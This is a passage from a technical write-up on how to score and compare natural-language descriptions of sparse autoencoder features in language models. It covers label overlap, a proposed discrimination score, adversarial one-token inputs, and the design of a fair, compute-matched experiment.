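A description can also predict one feature's activations well but fit many other features equally well. McCann examined labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features.

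We can express this in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722\approx 9.5$ bits. If $n_a$ features have label $a$, the information still missing after reading a feature's label is, on average,

$$\sum_a\frac{n_a}{722}\log_2 n_a\approx 2.85\text{ bits},$$

which is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

Some of this overlap is harmless, because the 101 features come from two models and 18 layers, and a researcher normally knows which layer a feature belongs to. Several layers may also represent plural nouns for good reason. But the researchers' notes show that the short label often leaves something out. Some of these features respond mainly in algebra, some in scientific text and some in several languages. A test on random texts would rarely reveal these differences.

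McCann proposes a *discrimination score*, which measures how well a description distinguishes a feature from others that are active on many of the same texts. For each of these neighbours, the researcher collects pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour. A language model then judges how well the description fits each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the feature's text fits better, so "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 if it described the feature and its neighbours equally well. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this takes 64 judgements per feature.

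The score is so far only a proposal. It seems particularly suitable for comparing an agent with dataset sampling, because it depends on distinguishing similar features, which careful boundary inputs should help with. McCann's simpler alternative, dividing a description's ordinary score by the number of features that share it, works less well. It would penalise an accurate label because other features have the same one, and someone could avoid the penalty by changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural".

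### Inputs designed to break a description

Test sentences written by a language model are usually fairly typical, so they may miss unusual inputs that activate a feature. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted the GCG search to look for small changes to a text, such as replacing one token, that switch SAE features on or off. They found that in most of their scenarios, such changes could alter which features were active without notably affecting the language model's own activations.

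A researcher could use the same search to test a description. The search would start from a text that doesn't fit the description and look for a one-token change that activates the unit even though the text still doesn't fit. Finding such a change would prove that the description is incomplete, but it wouldn't show whether such texts occur in practice, so these results should not count towards a score for ordinary text.

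### A fair comparison

To find out whether chosen inputs lead to better descriptions, an experiment should give several conditions the same units and the same language model for writing and revising the descriptions. Four conditions would separate the main questions:

1. The model sees dataset exemplars only.
2. It also sees the unit's responses to a list of chosen inputs, fixed in advance.
3. It sees the exemplars and then chooses its own inputs adaptively.
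4. It chooses its own inputs without seeing any exemplars.

Comparing the second and third conditions shows what adaptive choice adds, and comparing the third and fourth shows how much the agent depends on exemplars. All descriptions should have the same maximum length. Paulo and colleagues note that current scores do not account for length, so without a limit a condition could gain an advantage by listing every input that worked.

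The units should be a random sample from several layers, including both single-token features and more general ones. Researchers should adjust prompts and thresholds on a separate set of units, so that no method is tuned on the units used for scoring.

#### The same total budget

Each condition should be able to use the same amount of computation, including the agent's own tokens. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about

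$$C\approx 2\,(P_{\text{net}}T_{\text{net}}+P_{\text{agent}}T_{\text{agent}}),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters each model uses per token and $T$ is the number of tokens it processes. If the network has 2 billion parameters and the agent 50 billion, one agent token takes as much computation as 25 tokens in the network. An agent that processes 100,000 tokens then uses the equivalent of 2.5 million tokens of corpus text on one unit.

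In the exemplar condition, this amount could go towards a larger corpus, or towards writing many descriptions from different samples of exemplars and keeping the one that does best on separate texts. The best of many descriptions is a much stronger competitor than a single attempt. In the comparison where an agent cost 34 times as much as a single description, the same budget would have covered 34 descriptions from exemplars.

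One pass over the corpus can serve many units, so the experiment should include results for one unit, for 100 and for a full dictionary, with the compute for the pass divided by the number of units in each case.

#### Three separate results

Researchers should first report how well each description scores on natural texts that none of the compared methods used to write or revise descriptions. For rarely active units, they can test extra activating texts and then weight the results to match the true frequencies, so that the sample's higher base rate doesn't distort precision. They should report recall and precision separately, because an average would hide whether a description is too broad or too narrow.

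The second result should be for boundary inputs, on which the descriptions disagree. If each description were used to generate its own test, vague and precise descriptions would be tested on different inputs. Instead, a separate language model could read the descriptions from all four conditions, without knowing which condition produced each one, and write the boundary inputs. For example, a sentence about badminton would distinguish the description "tennis" from "racket sports". Every description would then be used to predict the unit's response to every input.

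Whether a boundary input is fair depends on the description. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical pattern should keep responding when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not.

The third result should be the share of rare triggers that each description predicts. The researcher can look for these triggers with a much larger corpus, a vocabulary scan and an optimiser such as EPO, using the same searches for every unit and keeping the findings from all four conditions. The measured share will be too high if the searches miss triggers that the descriptions also miss, so it is important to use several kinds of search.

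Because all the conditions describe the same units, the analysis can compare them unit by unit. If the difference between two conditions has a standard deviation of 0.3 across units, 100 units give a standard error of 0.03, and only a gap of about six percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance. With the ten features per layer in SAGE's evaluation, the standard error for a single layer would be about 0.09, small enough to detect a very large improvement but not a modest one.
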